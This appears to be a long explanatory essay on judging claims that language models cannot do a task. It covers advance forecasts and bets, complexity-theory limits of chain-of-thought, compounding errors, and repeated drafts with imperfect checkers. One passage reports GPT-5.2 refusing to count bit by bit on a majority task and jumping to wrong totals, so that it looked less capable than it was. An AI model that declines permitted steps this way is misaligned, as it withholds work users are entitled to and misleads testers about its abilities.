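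Sotala also changed his estimate after readers pressed him. He had been about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture, but he lowered that to 30% at most after thinking through how a model might catch its own errors, for instance by repeatedly checking whether anything it had written contradicted something earlier. He had also expected models to keep improving in mathematics and programming while producing few novel results. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. The forecast of few novel results was wrong, at least for mathematics. His expectation about fields where a computer can't check the answers could still prove right.

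### Forecasts and bets made in advance

Egg Syntax's post is an early attempt to pin down whether language models can reason generally. It defines general reasoning as the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step, and to do so in novel situations. In mid-2024 the main evidence against the models was their poor performance at rearranging blocks, at scheduling and at ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Egg Syntax attached probabilities to what would happen next:

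- 75% that models would keep improving on the blocks and on ARC as they grew;
- 10% that models entirely on their own would reach the ARC prize mark, 85% of the puzzles, before systems that combine a model with other software;
- 60% that the next generation of models could reach that mark with the programming language Python and a simple loop, and 75% for the generation after;
- 65% that the existing architecture, with tools, would progress to doing original AI research.

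The second and third forecasts, for the model alone and the model with tools, get very different numbers. The forecast about Python has no definite meaning without a limit on computation, so a footnote sets one of 10,000 calls to the model per problem. According to another footnote, the forecast about original research can't really be made testable, and Egg Syntax declined to bet on either side of it.

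Four months later, a study of o1-preview reported much better results on the block problems, including versions in disguised wording. Egg Syntax added a note to the post saying this should significantly shift opinion towards models being capable of general reasoning. The follow-up project, *Numberwang* (2025), asked readers to predict the outcome of its main experiment and say what they would conclude from it about general reasoning. Asking in advance makes it harder to dismiss the test afterwards as irrelevant.

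A bet adds money and a judge to a claim. Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made such a bet on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists its ten tasks. Four are things one might expect of ordinary adults: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing short biographies without invented facts, and learning a new video game within hours. Two call for experts: writing legal briefs with no made-up cases and more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The other four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

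If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The terms budget roughly a million dollars of computation and ten person-weeks of effort per task. They allow some tailoring but rule out ten completely separate systems. The judges decide what is technically feasible, so a task doesn't count as failed merely because no company tried it. No number of failures proves an inability, but the bet can still be settled because the judges must rule after the deadline.

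Even so, some of the tasks are defined much more precisely than others. "Pulitzer-caliber" has no precise definition. The proof task was clarified after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it, and it now requires converting 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, using only results that a program can trace back to existing libraries.

Neither man has won yet. In early 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). At the end of that year, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and that perhaps none had solved any. Taylor, assessing the same question, thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

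The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so an AI system can clearly write very long formal proofs. That makes the proof task look far more achievable than it did in 2024, although 20 successes out of 20 on other people's papers is a demanding standard. The discovery task has to be done "with little or no human involvement". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but argues that current AI couldn't have reached it alone, because Alpöge guided the work for months. The bet never specified how much guidance counts as "little", and the judges may well end up arguing about that.

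### Whether a precise test captures the worry

In March 2025, Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, giving three-to-one odds, that by 2030 no AI would autonomously produce number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal in the field. According to Taylor's collection of predictions, Besiroglu's budget was at most $100,000 of computation per paper. Litt conceded in August 2026. No model had strictly met the terms, but after OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics, he expected a model to do so very soon.

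In an interview, Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* (2026), he said he had imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper would be able to write any of them. That turned out to be false, because the models' best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. He also found that the models didn't need some of the capabilities they had seemed to lack, because exceptional strength in other areas could compensate.

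Litt's test was precise, but a model can pass it without having what he thought it indicated. This is the main objection to turning complaints into tests. Critics who say that models don't understand have a broad worry, and each attempt to make it testable replaces it with something narrower that developers can optimise for. Fodor argued in 2025 that benchmarks measure something narrower than their names suggest. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) adds that the public tends to misread rising benchmark scores as a sign that AI agents will soon take everyone's job.

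A benchmark can also fail to measure the ability it is named for because its questions are flawed. One of the scheduling tests in Egg Syntax's original case against the models came from the benchmark Natural Plan. A reader found a meeting-planning problem whose official solution depended on a travel time the problem never gave and left out a person the planner was supposed to meet. Egg Syntax added a warning to the post. Failing such a question is not evidence that a model can't plan. A critic who cites a low score on a "planning" benchmark therefore has to show that it measures planning, just as a developer who cites a high score does.

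A better way to check the name is to see whether the score predicts performance on other tasks the name covers. If "abstract reasoning" is the right label, a model that does well on one set of puzzles should also do well on another set it has not trained on, and Yun and colleagues found that this doesn't always happen. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises the same issue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, called it a warning sign that people had named in advance. Marcus compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory, which didn't generalise to much else. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Results on tasks such as wedding planning would decide between these views in a way that the proof alone does not.

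A worry compatible with every possible result can't guide a forecast, because someone preparing for 2028 would do the same things whether it was true or false. Most worries do have consequences, but these are spread over many tasks, so a critic can name several tasks in advance and say how many successes would change their mind, as Marcus and Brundage did. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores pairs of forecasts in different fields. Each pair has an easier task that the author thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one at about 20%. Pairs like these show roughly how far a model has come, even if neither task captures the whole field. The author still found one result, in mathematics, more ambiguous than expected.

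Another option is to test the work people care about. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* sets out tasks from one employee's job, such as analysing data and writing a publishable article about the results. A task counts as completed if the employee would want to use the output. For the article, the model's first try includes two rounds of feedback from staff. The forecast for the article was a 5% chance of success by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029. This approach addresses the worry about jobs much more directly than any multiple-choice test, but its threshold depends on one person's judgement.

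## What step-by-step reasoning can make up for

Letting a model write before it answers is the easiest way for a critic to give it more resources, and theorists understand this addition better than any other. They have proved limits on what a transformer can solve when it must answer immediately, and have worked out how those limits change as it writes more. But the theorems are about inputs that grow indefinitely, so experiments are needed to show how much they matter for a prompt of a few hundred tokens.

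### Following a ball through a shuffle

Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4. The ball moves to position 2, then to 3, stays there during the third swap, and ends at 4.

A model that is allowed to write out its steps can do this. It writes 2, 3, 3, 4, computing each number from only the previous one and the next swap. One forward pass can easily do each step, and a shuffle of a thousand swaps takes a thousand such numbers.

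A model that has to answer at once can't work through a long shuffle one swap at a time. Each layer processes all the tokens simultaneously, so a network with 28 layers has 28 successive stages whether the shuffle has four swaps or four thousand. The network could instead merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, turning each pair into a single rearrangement, and merge those again in the next layer. Each layer would halve the number of rearrangements left, so four swaps would take two layers, a thousand would take ten and a million would take twenty. But for any fixed number of layers, some shuffles are too long for this method, and most complexity theorists believe that no other method avoids this limit.

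In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a harder version of the task, with arbitrary rearrangements of five items instead of swaps. Without written steps, the networks mostly scored about 20%, the score expected from randomly guessing a number from 1 to 5. Networks that wrote down the arrangement after each move solved the task.

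Richer training data alone does not explain why the successful networks did well. Li and colleagues trained other networks to output every intermediate arrangement without letting them read those outputs back, and these networks failed despite having the same information in training. When the task was adding numbers modulo 7, however, the network could combine the numbers in any order, and shallow networks trained in this way did well up to moderate lengths without reading anything back.

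### What TC⁰ means

Theorists use circuits to describe what a single forward pass can compute. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines these circuits in terms of four kinds of gate. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³.

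A forward pass fits this description because attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, takes a weighted average, which a few layers of gates can compute if some of them are majority gates. Replacing each layer of the network with a few layers of gates therefore gives a circuit of fixed depth. This argument applies when the numbers inside the network have about log n bits. If the number of bits stays fixed as the input grows, the class shrinks to AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates and can't compute whether a long string contains more ones than zeros.

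TC⁰ includes adding and multiplying numbers of any length, so the theorem doesn't explain why small models get 62 × 79 wrong when they answer immediately. It also includes parity, the question of whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. Transformers struggle to learn parity on long strings, even though a network that computes it exists. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, attribute this to an earlier finding by Hahn and Rofin. Changing any one bit changes the answer, and the weights that make a network this sensitive to every bit occupy such a narrow region that training doesn't find them in practice.

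Theorists' claim that a transformer can't track a long shuffle in one pass also depends on an unproven assumption. Nobody has shown that tracking the cups lies outside TC⁰, though nearly everyone in the field believes it does. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed it as open whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

### How much each length of reasoning adds

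Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, treat the number of written steps as a resource, as computer scientists treat time and memory. If t is the number of written steps for an input of length n, their main result is roughly

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

where TIME(t) is the class of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the class that some transformer solves with about t written steps. (The right-hand side leaves out logarithmic factors.) The squares come from attention, since each new token draws on all the earlier ones. This gives four cases:

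| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory, about log n bits |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups, but nothing that takes much longer than n² steps on a Turing machine |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P |

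A transformer gains almost nothing from logarithmically many steps. For an input of a thousand tokens, log n is about ten, and ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 allow only 1,024 different notes. Li and colleagues point out that a circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one, so the transformer didn't need to write one. They prove that, with some restrictions on how the network stores numbers, a transformer with this many steps stays inside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't find a concrete reasoning problem for which so few steps would help.

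With about n steps, the model can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The position of the ball is such a state. With about n² steps, the model can also solve directed connectivity problems, such as whether a list of one-way flights contains a route from Lima to Oslo. Transformers that answer without intermediate steps can't do this in general unless some widely believed conjectures are false.

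The proof for longer reasoning has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, writing one token per step of the machine. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has no tape, so it uses the tokens it has written as memory, with each one recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the moves to get that position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads off what it wrote.

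The positive results need more assumptions than the negative ones. Both assume that the network's numbers have about log(n + t) bits, and the limits need little more than that. The constructions also need a slightly altered version of the normalisation step in each layer and an idealised form of attention, which spreads its weight equally over the tokens it selects and gives none to the rest. Most important, the constructions prove only that suitable weights exist, and a training run may never reach them. A polynomial number of steps can also be very large. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, n² steps would be a million forward passes.

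Kolaitis and Sengupta also list a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention and no limit on the steps they write can simulate any Turing machine. The only computational limits on such transformers are those that computability theory proves for every program.

In practice, however, the number of reasoning steps is always limited, and *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that every such limit leaves some problems out of reach. For any reasonable number of steps r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0, some problems can be solved with r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not with r(n). For example, a model allowed about n^1.01 steps can solve problems that are out of reach with n. The results of Merrill and Sabharwal already implied a much coarser version, which compares r(n) with its ninth power. The new proof doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture about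 complexity classes, but it also doesn't identify a problem that anyone would want solved. Since some task is out of reach at every length of reasoning, the claim that a model can't do a task with a given amount of reasoning is interesting only if the task is.

### Tasks that need long reasoning

Other theorists take a particular task and ask how few reasoning steps it needs. Amiri and colleagues prove that parity, multiplication, finding a median and finding a route through a network all need a number of steps at least proportional to the size of the input. They assume "hard" attention, in which each attention head looks at a single token. Which token a head looks at can still depend on the whole input, so the result isn't obvious. For example, one head can check whether a string consists entirely of ones by looking for a zero. For parity, the proof fixes some of the bits so that every head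 looks only at those, and the model then gives the same answer whatever the remaining bits are. But parity depends on every bit, so the model must be wrong on some input.

Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and had them write the running parity after every bit, every second bit, every third bit and so on. The networks succeeded when they skipped up to about two of every three results, but not when they skipped more. Rows of dots helped much less than real intermediate results, even when the rows were much longer than the input.

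Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, assume instead that only a fixed amount of information can pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part while the model produces one token. They prove that three tasks then need a number of tokens at least proportional to the size of the input: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding two numbers in a list that combine with the last number to give a multiple of some m, and finding a route through a network.

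In one experiment, GPT-5.2 answered yes-or-no questions about problems of sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 questions per size. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy fell rapidly to the level of guessing as the problems grew. With reasoning on, its accuracy was nearly perfect at every effort level, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size. On some tasks that the theory classes as easy, such as finding the largest number in a list, the model was nearly perfect without reasoning.

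The majority task is to decide whether more than half the bits are ones, which is what a majority gate does. A single pass is enough in Merrill and Sabharwal's setting but not in that of Tomlinson and colleagues, and GPT-5.2 behaved as the latter's assumption predicts. Theorems about transformers are about simplified versions of them, and the choice of simplification can change whether a single pass is enough for even a task this basic.

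Results were less consistent when GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning was switched off and it was asked to write its steps in the answer. On the matching and route-finding tasks, a limit of 50 or 100 words closed only part of the gap, but 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy even at size 101. On the majority task, the model often refused to count bit by bit or jumped straight to a wrong total. It could very probably count, since it did so well with hidden reasoning. A tester who saw only the visible answers would have mistaken skipped steps for a missing capability.

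A model can solve some tasks in far fewer written steps than the input has tokens. For example, suppose a list gives a "next" number for each number, and the task is to follow ten of these links. Ten written steps are enough, whether the list has a hundred entries or a million.

### A bound that begins at 10^(10^34) tokens

Most of the limits on answering at once depend on conjectures about complexity classes. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first limit for multi-layer networks that doesn't depend on such a conjecture. Their task is a chain of lookups, each of which needs the result of the one before. For example, a prompt might list the river that runs through each village, then the village where each teacher lives, then the teacher of each pupil, and end with a question about which river runs through the village of Ana's teacher.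 The lists appear in the reverse of the order in which they are needed, which makes the task harder because a token can draw only on the tokens before it. The network therefore processes each village's entry before it reaches the information that shows which village matters.

For a chain of L such lookups (in a slightly more elaborate form), Chen and colleagues show that no network with L layers can always succeed if

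H × d × p ≤ n^(1/16^L).

H is the number of attention heads in a layer, d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits per number, and n is the length of the prompt. The left side measures how much information a layer can move for each token. One more layer makes the task easy for a very small network, and so do L written steps, even if the network has only one layer. This was the first proof without such conjectures that written steps give a transformer of this kind an advantage.

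Kurtulush calculated how long a prompt must be before the bound applies to a real model. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads of size 128 and uses 16 bits per number, so H × d × p is 57,344. The bound applies once the prompt length n reaches 57,344 raised to the power 16^28, or about 10^(10^34) tokens. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so no prompt could come near that length. For the larger Qwen-2.5-32B, with 64 layers, the threshold is about 10^(10^78). Even for a single-layer network as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model, the bound would not apply until about 10^76 tokens.

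The bound marks where failure is certain, and models may well start failing far earlier. But it concerns unimaginably long prompts, so it can't explain any error anyone has seen a language model make, and it doesn't prove that today's models can't combine several facts in a prompt of ordinary length.

### Testing the idea on ordinary questions

Kurtulush then tested whether the idea behind the bound still holds for prompts of a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. Kurtulush predicted that written steps would help a lot on questions that need many successive operations, and would do nothing or even harm on questions that don't. The experiment compared short direct answers with written steps in three open models of 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Kurtulush registered the hypotheses publicly in May 2026 and disclosed having already seen the smallest model's accuracy on two of the five benchmarks.

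Written steps added an average of 60.6 percentage points across the models on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and 60.5 on MATH, which contains harder mathematics questions. On the two multiple-choice sets, they added 3.2 points for MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and 1.4 for ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. The average gain on the programming test HumanEval was 1.2 points, but this figure is not informative on its own because the smallest model lost 29 points while the others gained 9 and 23.

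A comparison within GSM8K is better evidence than a comparison between benchmarks, because the questions are otherwise alike. When answering directly, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 54% of the problems that take one calculation and 18% of those that take four to six. With written steps, it solved 98% and 92%. Memorised answers don't explain the gap, since it was about as large on a version of the test with different names and numbers.

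Contrary to the prediction, writing out steps did not lower scores on the multiple-choice sets. The lack of a benefit is hard to interpret, because these questions have circulated for years and the models may have seen many of them in training. The models also got between 82% and 95% right on ARC-Challenge without any steps, which left little room for improvement.

The experiment's link to complexity theory is even weaker. Kurtulush assigned each benchmark to a complexity class, treating the mathematics sets as among the hardest problems in P and the multiple-choice sets as TC⁰. But complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with input size, and a word problem with two to eight steps doesn't grow. The plan also called for another language model to label each question by the basic task it resembled. Its agreement with Kurtulush's labels was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and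 1 is perfect, against a registered target of 0.7. It is safer to conclude only that arithmetic with several steps needs room to work through the steps, which doesn't depend on complexity theory.

Kurtulush acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the steps' content from that of the extra computation they bring. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that most experiments in this area have the same problem. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the gain, which suggests that the extra computation matters. But rows of dots didn't help LaMDA, and that result and the results on parity suggest that the content matters. Wang thinks that most of the reasoning happens in the network's internal states and that the text shows only part of it. The dispute matters less for a gap claim than it might seem, because the claim is about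 whether the model succeeds when it is allowed to write out steps, whatever the reason.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague and colleagues, 2024) had already reached a similar conclusion from a much wider analysis. It compared direct answers with step-by-step answers for 14 models on 20 datasets and collected results from more than 100 papers. Step-by-step answers helped a lot in mathematics and logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, as Kurtulush reports, 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response. The paper also found that written steps mainly help a model carry out symbolic operations, and that handing these operations to a dedicated solver works better still. Both studies tested steps that a prompt asks for. Models trained to reason at length may gain on a broader range of questions.

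### Do errors compound?

Suppose now that a task does need a long chain of steps. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has argued that such chains are doomed. By the same arithmetic as for the sliding puzzle, a chain of n tokens with an error rate of e per token comes out right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ,

which shrinks exponentially. Take an error rate of one in a thousand and a chain of 8,500 tokens. The probability of success is 0.999^8500, or about 0.02%.

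Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote chains of roughly that length on Tomlinson and colleagues' largest majority problems and got about 75% of them right, where guessing would give 50%. That is a poor result for counting ones and zeros, but it is what we would expect if about half the chains had come out right and the model had guessed on the rest. For half the chains to be right, the rate of fatal errors would have to be about one in 12,000 tokens. The formula's arithmetic may therefore be fine, but its predictions depend on e, which has to count only the errors that ruin the answer.

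The argument has three premises: errors are independent and equally likely at every step, every error is fatal, and the model never corrects one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, adopt these premises for a moment and turn the argument round. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task that it completes at least half the time has about

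ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. That is 69 steps for p = 99% and 693 for p = 99.9%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly register on a test of single steps, yet it makes the feasible task ten times as long. The same formula that seems to doom long chains predicts rapid progress once errors are rare.

Their experiment tests the premise about independence. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is a failure to carry out simple instructions. Answering without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free after 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns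 for half the runs to contain an error, so the model's accuracy per turn was falling as the task went on.

Part of the decline came from the text getting longer. To test whether the model's own mistakes also contributed, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the conversation history at a chosen rate. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though they counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly. Larger models still had this problem. LeCun's formula therefore overestimates how well models do when they answer without reasoning.

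Models that reason before they answer didn't show the effect, and they completed far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If errors were independent, completing 2,100 steps half the time would require an error rate of about one in 3,000 per step.

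Some later measurements still show reliability falling exponentially with length. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave five reasoning models from one family problems of increasing size, such as adding up a list of as many as 500 numbers. The success rate fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list, but more slowly for larger models. Leaving aside a small floor in the success rate, the length over which it dropped by a factor of about 2.7 was 26 numbers for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 364 for the one with 70 billion. Each doubling in model size increased that length by about 60%. On this evidence, LeCun was right that reliability decays with length, but wrong to reject the whole approach because of it. The gains do diminish, however, since a model has to more than double in size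 to handle lists twice as long.

How much an error in one step affects the final answer depends on the task. In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove that errors along a chain can stay bounded, grow in proportion to its length or grow exponentially, depending on how much a mistake in one step changes the next. Their example is 7 × 26, worked out in four steps: 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. If the model writes 15 instead of 14, multiplying by ten turns an error of 1 into an error of 10, and the answer becomes 192. A chain with many such multiplications would magnify the error each time. In a running total, an error of 1 stays the same size. In some other methods, errors shrink as the method continues. For example, a common way to find a square root is to keep averaging a guess with the number divided by that guess,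 and a mistake along the way only adds a few rounds.

The premise that errors are never corrected is most clearly false when a program checks every step. Levent Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17 million lines, and the Lean community certified it as correct in November 2026. If each line had independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal, uncorrected error, a proof that long would have been correct about once in 24 million attempts. With a checker, a wrong line can be retried, and the rest of the proof is unaffected.

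### Facts and details that no reasoning recovers

Written steps give a model more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. They don't add information about the world, because the model produces every step from the prompt, its weights and perhaps some random numbers.

Step-by-step reasoning can help with one question but not with another that looks equally hard. A model that has never been asked whether 1,003 is prime can try small divisors and find that it is 17 × 59. But if the model is asked who ran the post office in a particular village in 1911, and the name is neither stated nor implied in its training data or the prompt, it can at best produce a plausible guess, however long it reasons. An intermediate case is a fact that the model has learned but doesn't produce at the first attempt. Writing down related facts may help the model find it. The small gains on MMLU and ARC-Challenge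 are consistent with this, since many of their questions mostly test whether the model knows something, but they are only indirect evidence because those questions are so familiar.

The same applies to perception. A model that takes images as input first converts the picture into lists of numbers. If a thin clock hand disappears in that conversion, the model can reason at length about how clocks work and still be unable to tell the time. Extra reasoning may therefore help little even with visual questions that people find easy. Looking again at a higher resolution could help, as a search engine could help with the village post office, but a critic who allows either is letting the model use tools as well as written steps.

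## What several drafts can make up for

Writing several drafts gives a model more chances to solve a problem, but it doesn't add facts or let the model work through a longer chain of steps. The extra chances can still change the verdict on what the model can do. A model that solves a problem once in fifty tries will usually look incapable if tested once, but someone who collects a hundred drafts and can recognise a correct one will probably get a solution.

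### The arithmetic of repeated drafts

Suppose that each draft is right with probability p, independently of the others. One draft is wrong with probability 1 − p, and k drafts are all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model succeeds 2% of the time, a hundred independent drafts will include at least one correct one about 87% of the time, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

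In practice nobody knows p, so testers have to estimate pass@k from a finite pile of drafts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, did this for Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. They wrote 164 small programming problems with tests, called HumanEval, and had the model write n = 200 drafts for each. If c of the n drafts are correct, their estimate for that problem is

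1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k drafts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong drafts. With ten drafts, one of them correct, there are 252 ways to choose five, and 126 of them miss the correct draft, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, because any k drafts picked from n independent ones are themselves independent. Putting c/n into the first formula instead gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, in this case. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Its result is too low on average because the curve flattens as p grows, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

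Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one draft and 70.2% with a hundred. The problems varied widely in difficulty. Codex's drafts were correct 90% of the time for adding 1 to every number in a list, 17% for adding up the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% for undoing a simple scrambling of letters in groups of three. With ten drafts, the chance that at least one is correct is nearly 100% for the first problem, 84% for the second, and 5% for the third. With a hundred drafts, the chance for the third rises to 39%.

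The formula applies to individual problems, not to a benchmark's average score. If a model succeeds 4% of the time on half of a test's problems and never on the rest, its average score is 2%. A hundred drafts would solve about 49% of the test, but putting the 2% average into the formula gives 87%. A low average score is therefore a poor guide to how much repeated drafting will help.

### The checker sets the limit

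The 87% figure assumes a perfect checker. Only about two of the hundred drafts would be correct, so if the model makes the same mistake in thirty of them, a majority vote would select that mistake.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much more often a model writes a correct answer than a selection method picks one. They had the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 10,000 drafts for each of 128 problems from MATH. The first 100 drafts included a correct answer for 82.9% of the problems, and the full 10,000 did for 98.44%. They also tried three ways of choosing an answer without the answer key: a majority vote, the draft a second model scored highest, and a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 drafts, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems correct. The extra drafts were nearly useless because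 none of these methods could reliably pick out the correct answers.

Using several drafts looks much more promising for programming tasks, because they come with tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in open-source software, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one draft and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one draft. Several drafts from a weaker model can also cost less than one from a stronger model. Five drafts per fault from DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one draft per fault from Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

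But tests for a program are not a proof that it works. Let s be the chance that a checker accepts a correct draft and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the model keeps writing until the checker accepts something, the accepted draft is correct with probability

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

If a checker accepts every correct draft and 5% of incorrect ones, a draft it accepts from the model with p = 2% is correct only 29% of the time. For a model with p = 40%, the same checker gives 93%. Writing more drafts makes the checker more likely to accept one, but doesn't change the chance that an accepted draft is correct.

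In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) collected programs that had passed the original HumanEval tests and ran them against a much larger set of hidden tests. Programs from weaker models failed the larger set more often. Even with unlimited drafts, several of the models could not have matched a single draft from GPT-4o, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. Most of this effect came from coding problems whose tests were poor, so better tests should shrink it.

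This seems to contradict the result on SWE-bench Lite, where a weak model with many drafts overtook stronger ones, but the scoring was different. Brown and colleagues used the same tests to choose a fix and to grade it, so any wrong fix that passed the tests counted as a success, and the 56% may be too high. Stroebl and colleagues point out that the gaps they found would not have shown up if they had graded with the original tests. Formal proofs don't have this problem, because the checker accepts only valid proofs.

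When wrong answers do harm, writing more drafts can make the results worse, even if drafting takes no time or compute. Suppose half of a set of problems are easy, with every other draft correct, half are beyond the model, and the checker wrongly accepts one bad draft in twenty. After ten drafts, nearly all the easy problems have an accepted answer, but so do 40% of the impossible ones. After a hundred drafts, 99% of the impossible problems have an accepted wrong answer, and the model has solved almost no more of the easy ones. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized models for faulty programs, the best number of drafts was often five or fewer, and it was zero for weak models when the penalty was high.

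A language model can act as the checker, but it has to be good at checking. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) revisits an experiment in which GPT-4 judged its own plans for rearranging blocks. It rejected only 1 of 55 valid plans but accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. Of the 92 plans it accepted, 59% were valid, compared with 55% of all the plans, so its approval was almost no evidence that a plan was valid. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may judge far better. A critic or developer still has to measure both error rates, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error the checker makes.

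Checkers can also be too strict. For 122 competition problems, Brown and colleagues ran the tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of the problems some of those solutions failed. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests whose results could change when the same program was run again. If a checker never accepts a wrong draft, rejecting correct ones only means that the model has to write more drafts. Wrong rejections are a bigger problem for a tester who is counting failures, because the count then includes correct drafts.

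### Guessing and very large k

Ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 94% of the time, since the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. For a yes-or-no question, ten guesses include the right answer 99.9% of the time. Random guessing is therefore usually enough to disprove a claim that a model "can't" answer such questions in ten drafts, so a model that disproves it hasn't demonstrated any skill.

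The same thing happens more slowly with open-ended questions. Brown and colleagues remark that any model that gives every possible text some probability will solve every problem if it can write unlimited drafts. In their most extreme result, Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one draft and 57% with 10,000. Many answers in school mathematics are short numbers, and someone who picked whole numbers below 1,000 at random would almost certainly hit a given one within 10,000 tries. Without reading the drafts, it is hard to tell how much of the 57% came from doing the mathematics rather than guessing.

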